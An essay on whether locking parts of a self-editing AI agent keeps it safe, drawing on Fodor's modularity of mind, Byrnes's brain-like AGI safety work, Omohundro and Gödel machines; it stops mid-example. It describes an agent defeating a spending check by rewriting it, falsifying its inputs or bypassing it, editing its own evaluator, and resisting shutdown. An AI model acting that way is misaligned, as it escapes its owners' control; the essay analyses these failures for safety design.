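# Unmodifiable Internal Modules as a Safety Property in Self-Editing AI

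## What an unmodifiable module is, and what a self-editing AI can change

The Müller-Lyer illusion is a drawing of two straight lines that are the same length but look unequal. Each line has short fins at both ends. On one line the fins fold back over the shaft, like arrowheads. On the other they spread outward, and that line usually looks longer. The German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer devised the figure in 1889. Psychologists and philosophers still discuss it because the second line goes on looking longer even after a viewer has measured both with a ruler and learned that they are equal.

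This persistence suggests that some mental processes are closed to reasoning, though researchers dispute how closed human perception is. Such closure may also be useful in AI safety. Some AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks) can now rewrite parts of themselves, including the instructions and code that shape their behavior. They might also rewrite the parts that keep them safe. A fixed module is a part that the agent cannot rewrite, whether or not its developers can.

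### Fodor's account of a module

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the idea of a mental module its standard form in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He argued that the mind contains specialized mechanisms as well as general powers such as thought. He thought the systems behind perception and language were the most likely to be modules.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists the nine features that Fodor associated with modules. A module handles a restricted subject matter, such as faces or the grammar of sentences. It starts automatically when the right stimulus arrives. Other parts of the mind receive its results but not its intermediate steps. It is fast, which for Fodor meant about half a second or less. It cannot draw on most of what the person knows. Its outputs are fairly simple, closer to "dog" or "chair" than to "proton". It occupies its own neural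 circuitry and develops in children on a characteristic schedule. It also breaks down in characteristic ways, so some people lose the ability to recognize faces but keep the rest of their vision.

Fodor declined to define "modular" strictly. He counted a system as modular if it had these features "to some interesting extent", and did not require all nine. Two of them matter most for self-editing AI.

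A module is informationally encapsulated if it cannot use most of the information in the whole system. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, compared a module to a special-purpose computer with its own database. The module can use that database and current sensory input, but at least some information available to other mental processes must be unavailable to it. A module for understanding speech, for example, would have access to the incoming sounds and a grammar of the language, but not to the listener's opinion of the speaker.

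Fodor argued by elimination that perception uses some, but not all, of a person's background knowledge. It must use some because the signals that reach the eye could come from many different scenes, and the visual system needs more information to determine which one is present. It cannot use all of it, because the Müller-Lyer illusion persists even after a person measures the lines and learns that they are equal. Wanting the illusion to go away does not help either, so at least some wishes, like some beliefs, seem not to affect perception.

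Cognitive penetration, the influence of beliefs, goals or wishes on how perception itself works, is roughly the opposite of this closure. The match is inexact because a system could be closed to everything the person believes and still take in information from another sense. Hearing speech may be like this, since seeing a speaker's lips can change the syllable a listener hears.

Mandatory operation means that the process starts when its stimulus appears and runs to the end, whatever the person wants. For example, English speakers cannot hear spoken English as mere noise. Fodor's example of the blink reflex is both mandatory and closed off from what the person believes. If an old friend jabs a finger toward your eye, you blink even if you trust the friend completely. The reflex has no access to that trust, and you cannot decide not to blink. The Illusions Index, an online catalogue of illusions,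 describes the Müller-Lyer illusion in the same terms, saying that the visual system continues to output the "different length" appearance after the viewer knows it is wrong.

### Three properties that the illusion runs together

A viewer of the Müller-Lyer figure cannot rewrite the process that makes the lines look unequal, cannot influence it with what they know, and can stop its output only by looking away. These three properties are separate, and ordinary machines often have one without another. The people in a house cannot reprogram their smoke alarm or give it the information that someone is making toast, but they can take out its battery. A tax calculator may have locked code and still accept any income its user types in. A spelling checker can run on every word without using any information about what the writer intended, yet the writer can still add misspellings to its dictionary.

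The illusion is good evidence that knowledge does not change a module's output and that the viewer cannot switch the module off. It is much weaker evidence that a module cannot be rewritten, because the viewer with the ruler has not tried to rewrite anything and would not know how. Fodor could treat these matters as linked because he thought the limits on a module's information came from the architecture of the mind and so were relatively permanent. They are separate in software, where a program may be unaffected by an agent's beliefs while it runs, yet be stored in a file that the same agent can edit between runs.

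The illusion also affects behavior less than one might expect. A carpenter who sees the lines as unequal will still cut two equal boards by relying on a ruler. The visual process keeps producing the illusion, but slower reasoning overrides it. A safeguard that an agent could override in this way would provide little protection.

### The layers of a self-editing agent

An AI agent of the current kind has two main parts. The base model is a trained neural network, whose behavior depends on billions of numerical weights. The harness is the code, prompts, tools and memory around the model that turn it into an agent. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, write this as a short formula. A model M, running inside a harness H on a task in environment E, produces a record of actions τ, and a scoring program J gives that record a score:

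τ ~ Run(M, H, E),  y = J(τ).

In the process they study, the system uses the records from one round to revise the harness H<sub>k−1</sub> into H<sub>k</sub>, leaving M and J unchanged. H<sub>k</sub> then handles later tasks, and the system uses those records to make the next revision.

A self-editing AI makes lasting changes to itself. An agent that only repairs a customer's program has not edited itself, because it will approach the next job exactly as before. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write software, counts an agent as self-evolving only if it retains a change to itself and the change improves its later work. The survey orders the possible changes by depth. A deeper change can affect more decisions and is harder to trace or undo.

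With the evaluator added at the bottom, the layers run roughly from easiest to hardest to change:

| Layer | What it holds | Example of an edit | Usual status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and prompts | Notes from earlier tasks, standing instructions | Recording that a project's tests need a certain setting | Editable |
| Tools and skills | Small programs and written procedures that the agent can use | Writing a script that looks up many spreadsheet rows at once | Editable |
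| Harness code | The loop that calls the model, error recovery, permissions | Changing what happens after a failed step | Editable in many research systems, in few products |
| Base-model weights | The numbers inside the neural network | Further training on records of the agent's own work | Usually frozen |
| Evaluator and outer loop | The test that scores edits, and the procedure that proposes, tests and keeps them | Changing what counts as a pass | Usually frozen |

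Edits to the upper layers can be ordinary. Wei and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a coding agent working on spreadsheets wrote itself tools to look up and summarize data. It needed 3 tool calls for the first task instead of 13, but the task took about 55% longer because the agent had to write the tools. A separate series of runs showed savings from the second task onward.

Less research goes into changing the deeper parts of an agent. Of the 108 methods that Zhou and colleagues catalogue, 51 mainly change memory, skills, tools or context, 43 change the harness (the code and workflow that organize the agent's work), and 14 change the weights. Only six of the 75 methods from 2026 change the weights. Deep changes are even rarer in commercial products. Many coding products keep memories or skills between sessions and a few allow changes to the harness, but as of September 2026 none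 publicly offered weight updates learned from its users' code.

Wei and colleagues point out practical reasons for leaving the weights alone: harness edits need no retraining, work on models sold only through an online interface, and leave text and code that people can read and compare. The agents in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) keep everything they learn in the harness, though that paper also lists methods that update weights during use, some by reinforcement learning. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a robotics paper that shares its main title with the survey, went slightly beyond harness edits by training a new planning model on verified records of their robot agent's work. They found that most of the earlier systems they reviewed adapt one component while the evaluator and the base-model weights stay fixed.

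The evaluator tends to stay fixed even when researchers try to make everything else editable. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier coding agent that rewrites its own code, by making the procedure that proposes improvements editable too. The new agent started with one tool for running shell commands and another for editing files, and its instructions let it modify any part of its codebase. But the base model and the evaluation protocol stayed frozen. The main experiments also used a handcrafted rule to choose which earlier versions of the agent to build on, though a preliminary test made that rule editable.

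*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) divides the prompt that tells a model how to propose improvements into a fixed part and a "method text" that the model may rewrite. A checking step rejects new method text that contains task names, mentions the test sets held back for later, or includes an instruction to weaken a check. The same language model acts as the agent, proposes changes to it, and rewrites the method for proposing them, but it cannot change the evaluator or the outer loop.

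Weights and evaluators stay frozen for different reasons. Changing weights takes training runs, computing power and access to the weights. An evaluator is often an ordinary script, no harder to edit than any other file. Designers freeze it because an agent that can edit its own test can raise its score without getting better at the task, which is a form of objective hacking. The bottom row of the table therefore describes a choice about permissions more than a technical obstacle. An agent's edit boundary separates what it can change in itself from what it can't, and someone has to decide where that boundary goes and enforce it.

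### A spending limit and three ways to lose it

Consider an agent that orders supplies for a small laboratory. Its owners allow it to spend $1,000 a day, and they add a small checking program to enforce the limit. If the agent has already spent S dollars today and proposes a payment of p dollars, the check returns "yes" when

S + p ≤ 1,000

and "no" otherwise. The agent can also edit its own harness, and an evaluator keeps any edit that increases the number of completed orders.

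The simplest way to lose the protection is for the agent to rewrite the check, which even an agent with no hostile intent might do. Several orders in the logs failed at the checking step, and an agent looking for the causes of failed orders may treat the check as another fault to repair. If it raises the limit from 1,000 to 10,000, more orders go through, the score rises, and the evaluator keeps the edit.

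If the owners now lock the file that contains the check, the agent can still feed it false inputs. Suppose the figure for S comes from the agent's own memory, and the agent has spent $800 by noon. While shortening its notes to save space, it drops a $600 order, so the memory now gives S as $200. The next order costs $700. The unmodified check correctly adds 200 and 700, gets 900 and returns "yes", but the true total for the day is $1,500. Wei and colleagues describe the general mechanism, in which a change to shared context, scheduling or error recovery can alter the inputs of unchanged components. The Müller-Lyer figure exploits a similar weakness, since its fins present a closed process with a pattern that it gets wrong every time.

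The agent can also stop calling the check. It might write a new ordering tool that goes straight to the supplier's payment page, perhaps because the old tool was slow. The check is still intact and has accurate figures, but no payment passes through it. The check also can't stop a payment if the harness calls it but ignores the result. Wei and colleagues guard against this sort of accident with the rule that "creating capabilities must not confer authority," so building a new payment tool should not give an agent permission to pay.

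So a safeguard of this kind has to meet three conditions:

- **Unrewritable.** The agent cannot change the check, its settings or the software that runs it.
- **Correctly informed.** The facts that the check depends on reach it by a route that the agent cannot falsify, such as the bank's own record of payments.
- **Always consulted.** Every payment goes through the check, and a "no" stops the payment.

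Together, these three conditions are enough to enforce the limit. The day's total starts at zero, and each payment has to pass a correct test against the true total, so no payment can carry the total above $1,000. If any condition fails, the agent can again get around the limit in the way that condition blocked. But the guarantee covers only the rule as the owners wrote it. The agent could still waste $1,000 every day, and if $1,000 was the wrong limit, the conditions would still enforce it.

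Encapsulation provides only part of what the owners need. It keeps the agent's arguments from affecting the check, because the formula has no input for a claim that today's order is urgent. But the check must still receive data from the bank, because without any outside information it would have no figure for S.

How secure a safeguard is depends largely on which layer it is in. A sentence in the prompt that tells the agent to stay under $1,000 is in the layer that is easiest to change, and no program enforces it. A check in the harness code is safer only if the agent cannot edit that code, and Wei and colleagues list permissions, approvals and sandboxes (closed-off environments for running programs) among the normal functions of a harness. The base model could be trained to refuse large payments. An agent that edits only its harness could not undo that training, but it could change the prompts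 the model acts on. For robots, Wei and colleagues recommend keeping authorization checks, emergency stops, and limits on force and speed entirely outside the editable part.

### The question and three answers to it

People did not choose which of their mental processes would be closed to them, but the designers of a self-editing agent can choose which of its parts to close. The question is whether such closure makes a mind stable, and whether an AI agent that can rewrite its own prompts, tools, code or weights would lose that stability. One view is that fixed parts protect a mind. Fodor thought that an animal that saw what it wished to see would not last long, and an agent that could argue its way past its own safeguards might be in similar trouble. Another view is that locking is unnecessary, because a rational agent would judge each possible edit by its current goals and keep the safeguards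 that serve them. The opposing worry is that fixed parts preserve mistakes, such as a wrong spending limit, and hold back improvement. Zhang and colleagues argue that a self-improving system whose method of improving is fixed can only get better within the bounds its designers initially thought of.

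## The case that a mind is safer when reasoning cannot reach some of its parts

The case for closing parts of a mind to reasoning draws on arguments about perception and motivation. Jerry Fodor argued that people find out whether their beliefs are true by looking and listening, and that this works badly if the beliefs can change what they see and hear. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that everything people want traces back to a small and mostly inborn part of the brain, which learning does not replace. Neither argument is about agents that rewrite their own prompts or code, so applying them to such agents requires further premises.

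### Why beliefs should not shape their own test

Fodor's opponents were the psychologists of the "New Look", a movement associated with Jerome Bruner in the 1950s. Pylyshyn (1999), in *Is vision continuous with cognition?*, compares their view of perception to a view of science: the perceiver combines partial clues from the world with existing knowledge and expectations. Fodor agreed that perception involves inference, but he thought it draws on only a limited stock of knowledge.

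*Observation Reconsidered* (Fodor, 1984) illustrates the danger of letting all of a person's expectations influence perception. Suppose a philosophy lecturer unexpectedly remarks that Piglet has given Pooh a nudge. If hearing depended on everything the listeners expected, they would have trouble making out the words, because they would tend to hear what they expected instead. This does little harm in a lecture, but the same weakness could kill someone whose expectations about a dangerous animal were wrong.

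Fodor did not set out his argument in numbered steps, but his papers from the 1980s support this version:

1. An animal discovers many of its false beliefs by comparing them with what it perceives.
2. Some of its beliefs are false, and wanting something to be true does not make it true.
3. If beliefs and wishes can shape perception, they will tend to bring it into agreement with them, whether or not they are true.
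4. Perception that agrees with a false belief cannot show that the belief is false.
5. Therefore perception is a better check on beliefs when beliefs and wishes have little influence on it.

Step 3 needs some defense, because background knowledge often helps people interpret an unclear signal. The problem arises when they count the same belief twice. Suppose a walker thinks snakes are rare on a certain path, and puts the odds that a long thin shape there is a snake rather than a stick at 1 to 9. At dusk the walker sees a shape whose outline a snake is six times as likely as a stick to produce. Multiplying the odds by six gives 6 to 9, or a 40% chance of a snake. Now suppose the walker's vision had already used the belief about rarity, making the shape look more like a stick. If the walker treats this appearance as fresh evidence and applies the belief again, the odds fall to 6 to 81, or about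 7%, and the walker may not step aside.

A mind could avoid counting a belief as evidence for itself by keeping track of which beliefs influenced what it sees. If vision never uses those beliefs, the mind doesn't need to keep track. Encapsulation is therefore one way to keep evidence independent, and perhaps the one that takes the least work, but the argument does not show that it is the only way.

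Fodor also thought that encapsulation makes perception fast. Perception mostly deals with what is nearby at the moment, including food and predators, and searching everything an animal knows would take too long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that an encapsulated system is faster because it has less information to process. It also describes an experiment in which people saw a rapid series of pictures and had to match one to a description. They were 70% accurate with 125 milliseconds per picture and 96% accurate with 167. These results show that vision is fast, but not that encapsulation is the reason.

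This speed causes false alarms, which in Fodor's view are an acceptable tradeoff for missing less. Failing to notice a snake can be fatal, so it is worth wasting a little effort jumping away from sticks. His remark that wishful seeing gets animals killed is also plausible, but he offered it as common sense and gave no measurements of how animals with more open perception would fare.

He did not want the whole mind to work this way. He called the perceptual mechanisms "local, stupid, and extremely nervous", and thought that slower and better-informed reasoning had to correct them. He wrote that ignoring facts that do not show on the surface is a bad policy in the long run. His argument therefore supports an agent in which the process that supplies evidence is closed but the reasoning that weighs it stays open, rather than one in which everything is fixed.

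### Observations that opponents can share

Fodor's most ambitious claim for encapsulation was that it makes scientific observation theory-neutral. He meant that two organisms with the same perceptual psychology, given the same stimulation, will generally observe the same things however much their theories differ. For example, two physicists who disagree about what an instrument has detected will still both see its needle pointing to 7.

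To persuade an opponent by argument, a person needs premises that the opponent already accepts, and the more they disagree about, the fewer such premises there are. Observation doesn't require such prior agreement, so it can settle disputes that argument cannot. It also lets scientists see that a theory they like has made a false prediction. Some philosophers of science had objected that shared observations would leave scientific controversy unexplained. Fodor replied that controversy needs little explanation, since many theories can fit the same data. He thought the fact that scientists agree so often did need explaining, and that shared observation was part of the explanation.

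Fodor limited the claim to how things look. He excluded what people conclude from how things look, because forming a belief draws on everything a person knows. The claim also covers only what perceptual systems can represent. Fodor was willing to bet that people can observe that something is red but can only infer that it is a proton. An encapsulated check therefore cannot detect anything outside its small vocabulary, however well its designers or its genes protect it.

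Theory-neutral perception can still be wrong. The philosopher Paul Churchland objected that built-in assumptions shared by everyone would amount to a shared dogma. *A Reply to Churchland's "Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality"* (Fodor, 1988) answers that nobody had promised a guarantee of truth. Vision does rely on assumptions, for example about how solid objects project flat images onto the retina, but these are neutral in almost all scientific disputes. People can also discover and correct their own perceptual biases by relying on observations that the biases do not affect. For example, they can check the Müller-Lyer illusion with a ruler, because the fins do not change which mark on the ruler meets the end of the line. This method needs at least two checks that go wrong in different ways, so a mind with a single closed check would have no way to find that check's errors.

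In the same paper, Fodor points out that a person can indirectly raise their heart rate by touching their toes a hundred times, or lower it by taking a nap, but it doesn't follow that the heart responds to what the person believes or wants. He thought that people do something similar when they make an ambiguous drawing switch between its two appearances. They move their eyes to a different part of the drawing, and the switch follows automatically. This changes the input to the process but not how the process works.

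Pylyshyn defended a narrower version of the thesis. *Is vision continuous with cognition?* argues that "early vision", an important part of visual perception but not all of it, cannot use relevant expectations, knowledge or values in its computations. On Pylyshyn's account, thought affects perception only before early vision, when a person directs attention, and after it, when the person decides what the object is. Closing one stage to reasoning therefore does not protect the other stages. For example, a guard who believes that a building is empty may miss an intruder by looking elsewhere, or may see a figure and take it for a coat, even though early vision has worked perfectly.

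### Closed at birth or closed for life

Most of Fodor's reasons for encapsulation are that it is useful. Müller (2005), in *There must be encapsulated nonconceptual content in vision*, argued that vision could not get started without it. He began from the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following English instructions for handling the symbols. The man never learns what the symbols mean. Connecting a camera to the room would not help him, because its signals would reach him as more symbols he cannot read.

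Müller thought that a newborn would be in much the same position if signals from the eyes arrived as an unstructured code. Since babies do learn to see, some inborn mechanism must turn those signals into a spatial layout in which the baby can tell objects apart. The mechanism would follow built-in rules, such as joining neighboring elements and treating the outlines of objects as smooth. It could not depend on learned concepts, because the baby needs it to learn any, which is why Müller's title refers to "nonconceptual content".

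The argument establishes less than Fodor wanted. A newborn has few beliefs for the mechanism to exclude, so being closed to beliefs at birth means little. Müller himself compared the visual module to a computer's BIOS, the small built-in program that starts the machine and loads everything else. On some computers, users can change the BIOS settings after startup. He thought that how far learned concepts can affect the visual module later in life was an empirical question. Likewise, a self-editing agent might need a working program to start from without needing that program to stay the same.

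### Byrnes's two subsystems

An animal has to want food as well as perceive that it is near. Byrnes has written an online series about how to safely use AI that learns and thinks roughly as a human brain does. His *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* describes the January 2026 revision. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI that can do everything human intelligence can.) The series divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch and a part that does not.

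The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. Its learning rules and wiring plan are inborn, but its outputs are useless early in life, like those of a neural network with random weights, and become useful through experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. It contains specific inborn reactions, such as producing digestive enzymes during a meal, and sends the signals that train the learning subsystem, including reward. According to Byrnes, similar learning machinery produces very different animals because these signals differ. For example, a squirrel's brain might reward burying nuts, while a human's might reward gaining social status.

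Byrnes holds that all human desires, including those for friendship and justice, come directly or indirectly from the steering subsystem. One of his reasons involves MuZero, a program that learns to play games by reinforcement learning, which means adjusting its behavior to earn more reward. If its programmers set the reward to zero in every situation, it would make random moves forever, and more learning or better planning would not give it a goal. He also points to rodent experiments in which researchers found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that control aggression, parenting and sociability.

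### The mouse and the bird

Byrnes uses a mouse to explain why the steering subsystem needs senses of its own. A dark shape expanding in the upper part of a mouse's view is often a diving bird, and the mouse needs to run. It cannot safely learn this from experience, because the first attack might kill it. The reaction therefore has to be inborn, and the mouse's genes have to connect something that detects the shape to something that makes the mouse run.

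Byrnes argues that the visual cortex cannot be the detector because it learns from scratch. It finds patterns in whatever the mouse happens to see, then patterns among those patterns. One of them may correspond to expanding dark shapes overhead, but the genes do not determine which neurons will represent it, so they cannot specify a connection from those neurons to the circuit for running away.

They can specify a separate, simpler detector. In mammals this is the superior colliculus, a visual structure in the brainstem that works alongside the visual cortex. The neuroscientist David Linden has cited this duplication as an example of the brain's clumsy design. Byrnes disagrees and says he would also include two sensory systems in an AGI. Other senses have the same arrangement. Taste, for example, has one processing area in the cortex and another in the brainstem.

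Fodor argued for separation because he worried that beliefs would distort the evidence, whereas Byrnes argues for it because inborn wiring cannot connect to a concept that does not exist yet. Software developers can sometimes avoid Byrnes's problem by training a network first, finding a useful signal inside it, and then attaching a safeguard to that signal. But the problem could return in an agent that keeps changing its own weights, since a later change might move or remove the signal. A separate detector with its own inputs would keep working.

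Byrnes and Müller also disagree about the visual cortex. Byrnes thinks it learns from scratch, while Müller's argument requires inborn machinery for picking out objects. The two views could be compatible if the cortex's inborn wiring plan and learning rules were enough to pick out objects, or if the inborn machinery lay elsewhere. Many researchers reject Byrnes's starting point. He lists among his opponents most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, who believe evolution built specialized modules into the cortex. So people who agree that some parts of the mind are fixed may still disagree about which ones.

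### How fixed drives train a learner

The steering subsystem contains no concept of debt, popularity or soy sauce, so Byrnes needs to explain how people come to feel strongly about such things. Adam Marblestone, writing in the magazine Asterisk, gives the example of a scientist who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a colleague whose work they admire. Much of that shame comes from the steering subsystem, which cannot represent "colleague" or "admire".

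Byrnes's answer is a set of circuits, perhaps hundreds or thousands, that he calls Thought Assessors. Each one is part of the learning subsystem and learns to predict a particular steering signal. It starts with inputs from many neurons, and the connections that don't help it predict the signal weaken. Laughter may work this way. A baby laughs by instinct when it detects slight signs of danger but is basically safe, as when someone tickles it. Over the years, an assessor learns which patterns of thought come before laughter, and these become more abstract, so an adult may laugh at a joke about an awkward social situation. The steering subsystem receives a prediction that laughter is due without having to represent the joke.

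Marblestone reviews evidence that fits this picture. In young songbirds, certain neurons signal whether a note has moved closer to or further from the tutor's song the bird remembers. These error signals stop when the bird sings to a mate. A 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes's theory would put a large collection of specialized inborn rules. But a region could contain many cell types for other reasons, and Marblestone describes the theory as "far from validated in its details".

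The assessors also limit how much stability the fixed part can provide, because they are learned, and the signals they send to the steering subsystem therefore depend on a part of the brain that keeps changing. A person's capacity for shame could stay the same from childhood to old age while what triggered it changed completely. Byrnes notes that the steering subsystem is not perfectly fixed either, since the parts of the brain that do not learn from scratch still contain quantities that change with experience. In his theory, inborn drives limit what a person can come to care about but do not determine which goals the person adopts.

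### Defeating a drive without rewriting it

People can also get around a drive deliberately. Byrnes's example is Ozempic, a drug that reduces appetite. People who learn about the drug and decide to take it change the chemical signals that their hunger circuits act on, but they do not redesign the circuits. Byrnes says much the same about Adderall, melatonin and caffeine. He grants that if the steering subsystem "wants" people to eat under certain conditions, then Ozempic subverts that desire.

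Byrnes would prefer not to describe either subsystem as wanting anything, because he thinks only the whole person is an agent with goals. A person who takes an appetite drug usually does so for the sake of health or appearance, and on his theory those motives also depend on inborn drives. So when the person uses their intellect to suppress appetite, they are still acting on other drives from the steering subsystem.

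A safeguard bypassed in this way has still failed. The hunger circuits are intact, like the heart in Fodor's toe-touching example, but they no longer have their usual effect. The spending limit described earlier fails in the same way when an agent gives false figures to a check it cannot edit. Appetite drugs also took a great deal of collective intelligence to develop, far more than mice have. If this pattern carries over to AI, a fixed drive that restrains a weak agent may do little to restrain a more capable one, which can find more ways around it.

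### What Byrnes concludes for AI

Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to have a reward function, code that does part of the steering subsystem's job by defining what the AI finds rewarding. He also expects such an AI to keep learning after release. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* compares the developers to parents whose children grow up and move to a distant city. Careful early training may have little lasting effect, because the AI will eventually settle into whatever behavior suits its reward function and environment. This is the strongest support for fixed parts in Byrnes's work because, if he is right, the long-run behavior of an AI that keeps learning will reflect the part that learning doesn't change.

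But Byrnes does not conclude that a fixed reward function would make an AI safe. Programmers could write any reward function they liked, but he says nobody knows what they should write. If they rewarded an AI for increasing a company's bank balance, he thinks this would work for a while, then fail catastrophically once the AI could borrow money or break into the bank's website. Making the reward function impossible to edit would not help, since the fault was there from the beginning. Developers today can usually switch off a badly behaved system, change the reward and try again, but Byrnes warns that a sufficiently capable AI would foresee this and plan to prevent it. He therefore wants much more research on how to design reward functions, including how human social instincts produce kindness.

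He also restricts these conclusions to brain-like AGI and other agents built around reinforcement learning. He considers large language models, which get most of their abilities by imitating human text, a very different kind of algorithm. The self-editing agents described earlier mostly run on language models, so his argument applies to them only by analogy. The Asterisk essay adds that if language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence, his account of the brain may have little to offer AI safety.

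### From brains to self-editing AI

To get from human brains to a recommendation about self-editing agents, a supporter of fixed parts needs roughly these premises:

1. Human reasoning cannot change how some perceptual and motivational processes work. *Empirical, and disputed.*
2. People perceive more accurately, or have steadier motives, because of this. *Empirical, and hard to test.* Fodor and Byrnes explain why closure would be useful, but they have no similar species without it to use as a comparison.
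3. Some parts of a self-editing agent do comparable jobs. An evaluator, for example, checks the agent's work, and a permission check restrains it. *Partly empirical and partly a decision about what counts as comparable.*
4. An agent that can edit these parts will sometimes weaken them. *Empirical.* Researchers can test it by giving agents the opportunity.
5. Locking the parts prevents this, and the agent does not get the same result by another route. *Empirical.* Appetite drugs are a warning about the second half.
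6. The locked parts are good enough that preserving their mistakes does less harm than letting the agent change them. *Partly empirical and partly a judgment about which harms matter most.*

If all six premises hold, the agent is safer with those parts locked. The first two, about people, matter less than they may seem to. The other four are enough to support the conclusion, and even someone who accepted the first two would still need evidence about actual agents, because humans have never been able to directly edit their own visual system or hypothalamus.

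Premise 6 is also easier to accept for brains than for software. Byrnes thinks that the earliest vertebrates, about half a billion years ago, already had a simpler version of the steering subsystem. Natural selection has since had time to remove drives that reliably killed the animals that had them. A permission check that a developer wrote last month has not been through any similar selection, and locking it does not make it more likely to be correct.

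## The case that a rational agent would protect its own safeguards

Locking parts of an agent makes sense only if the agent might otherwise weaken them. Some AI theorists have argued that a sufficiently rational agent would not weaken its own safeguards, because it would reject any edit that served its current goals badly. If they are right, designers could concentrate on giving the agent good goals and sound reasoning, and leave it to protect its safeguards itself.

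### Why an agent would keep its goals

The best-known version of this argument comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers.

An agent that replaces its goals will then act on the new ones, and will probably achieve less of what it originally wanted. When it decides whether to make the change, it has only its original goals to judge by, so the change looks like a mistake. The transcript of Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to want to burn them, it would spend its future working against what it now values.

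Omohundro expected advanced agents to have consistent preferences because inconsistent ones waste resources. Someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis could drive in circles forever without ending up better off. An AI that can inspect its own design has a reason to remove such faults, and to state its goals clearly so that later versions will follow them. Self-editing agents that run on language models generally have no explicit utility function to protect. Whatever goals they have come from their weights and prompts, so the argument is more about where Omohundro thought AI was heading than how these agents work.

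Omohundro allowed three exceptions. An agent's utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for storing a different utility function. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. And an agent in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge and show it to rivals to deter them. He thought the first two were unlikely to matter much. The third is more plausible, and it shows that an agent can have a good reason to change its goals when others can see them.

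He also thought that barriers to self-modification would fail, because an agent would treat them as problems to solve if changing itself would serve its goals. If designers denied it access to its own code, or made it averse to changing that code, it could build other agents to do the forbidden computations. It could also write a new program that runs on top of its original code and change the new program instead. He concluded that designers should accept that AI systems will improve themselves and should make sure that the results are good.

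But the same reasoning gives an agent a motive to protect bad goals. Omohundro's main example was a chess-playing robot that resists being switched off because it cannot win games while it is off.

### When a goal gives no reason to keep a safeguard

An agent that preserves its goal will also preserve a safeguard only if the goal gives it a reason to. The agent described earlier orders laboratory supplies under a limit of $1,000 a day. If it values only completed orders, that goal gives it a reason to remove the limit, and removing the limit leaves the goal unchanged.

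An agent with the same goal might keep the limit if it expected that overspending would bankrupt the laboratory and end all future orders. It would keep the limit only as long as it expected this. If the agent discovered that nobody read the accounts until the end of the year, it might decide that a few large orders in January were safe.

The most promising case is an agent that wants to stay under $1,000 for its own sake. This agent values the limit, but not necessarily the program that enforces it. If it trusted its own arithmetic, it might delete the program to save time while still intending to obey the limit. The owners installed the program because they did not trust the agent's arithmetic. An agent that overestimates its reliability will tend to think its safeguards are redundant, even if its goals are good.

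### Rewriting only after a proof

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed an agent that would have to justify each change to itself. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown how mathematical statements can refer to themselves. A Gödel machine starts with one program that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and its utility function u.

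The proof searcher generates possible rewrites along with attempted proofs that they are worthwhile. The machine makes a rewrite only when it has proved that

u(rewrite now) > u(keep searching).

The right-hand side includes the possibility that continued searching will turn up a better rewrite later, so the machine doesn't accept the first small improvement it finds if waiting would be better. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem states this formally, assuming the axioms are consistent. Schmidhuber also described a looser version that replaces ">" with "≥", so the machine needs to prove only that a rewrite will not make things worse. Under the looser rule, it could delete a safeguard whose removal would not change its expected utility.

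At first, the machine can start a rewrite only through a single instruction, which checks that a proof has reached the required conclusion. An approved rewrite can replace almost all of the software, including the proof searcher, even though the initial check resembles a fixed module. Schmidhuber considered this an advantage. A proof that a rewrite is beneficial already covers its effects on all later rewrites, so the machine doesn't need a separate safeguard for each level of self-improvement.

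Gödel proved that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so a Gödel machine has to pass up improvements whose value it cannot prove. But if its axioms describe the environment incorrectly, it could correctly derive from them that a disastrous rewrite is beneficial. And if u counts only completed orders, the proof that the machine should delete its spending check may be easy to find.

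Practical self-editing agents do not use such proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, despite its name, judges its edits by the new version's benchmark performance.

### Three ways to judge a changed self

Whether Omohundro's argument works depends on how an agent calculates the value of changing itself. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, built a mathematical model to find out. At each step t, the agent chooses both an action in the world ǎ<sub>t</sub>, such as a chess move, and the policy π<sub>t+1</sub> that will choose its next action:

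a<sub>t</sub> = (ǎ<sub>t</sub>, π<sub>t+1</sub>).

In another version of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function u<sub>t+1</sub>, which indirectly changes its later behavior. An agent that keeps choosing its current policy or utility function never modifies itself.

The agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step. Utility that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ<sup>k</sup>, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later steps count for less. If γ is 0.99, utility 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as utility now, and the agent's total discounted utility is at most 1/(1 − γ) = 100. Everitt and colleagues always score the agent by its original utility function, u<sub>1</sub>, even if it later adopts another.

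Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. Suppose that it expects to average 0.6 per step if it keeps playing properly, and that a successor with no reason to win would average 0.1. The agent's decision then depends on which utility function it uses to judge the future and which policy it expects to be in control:

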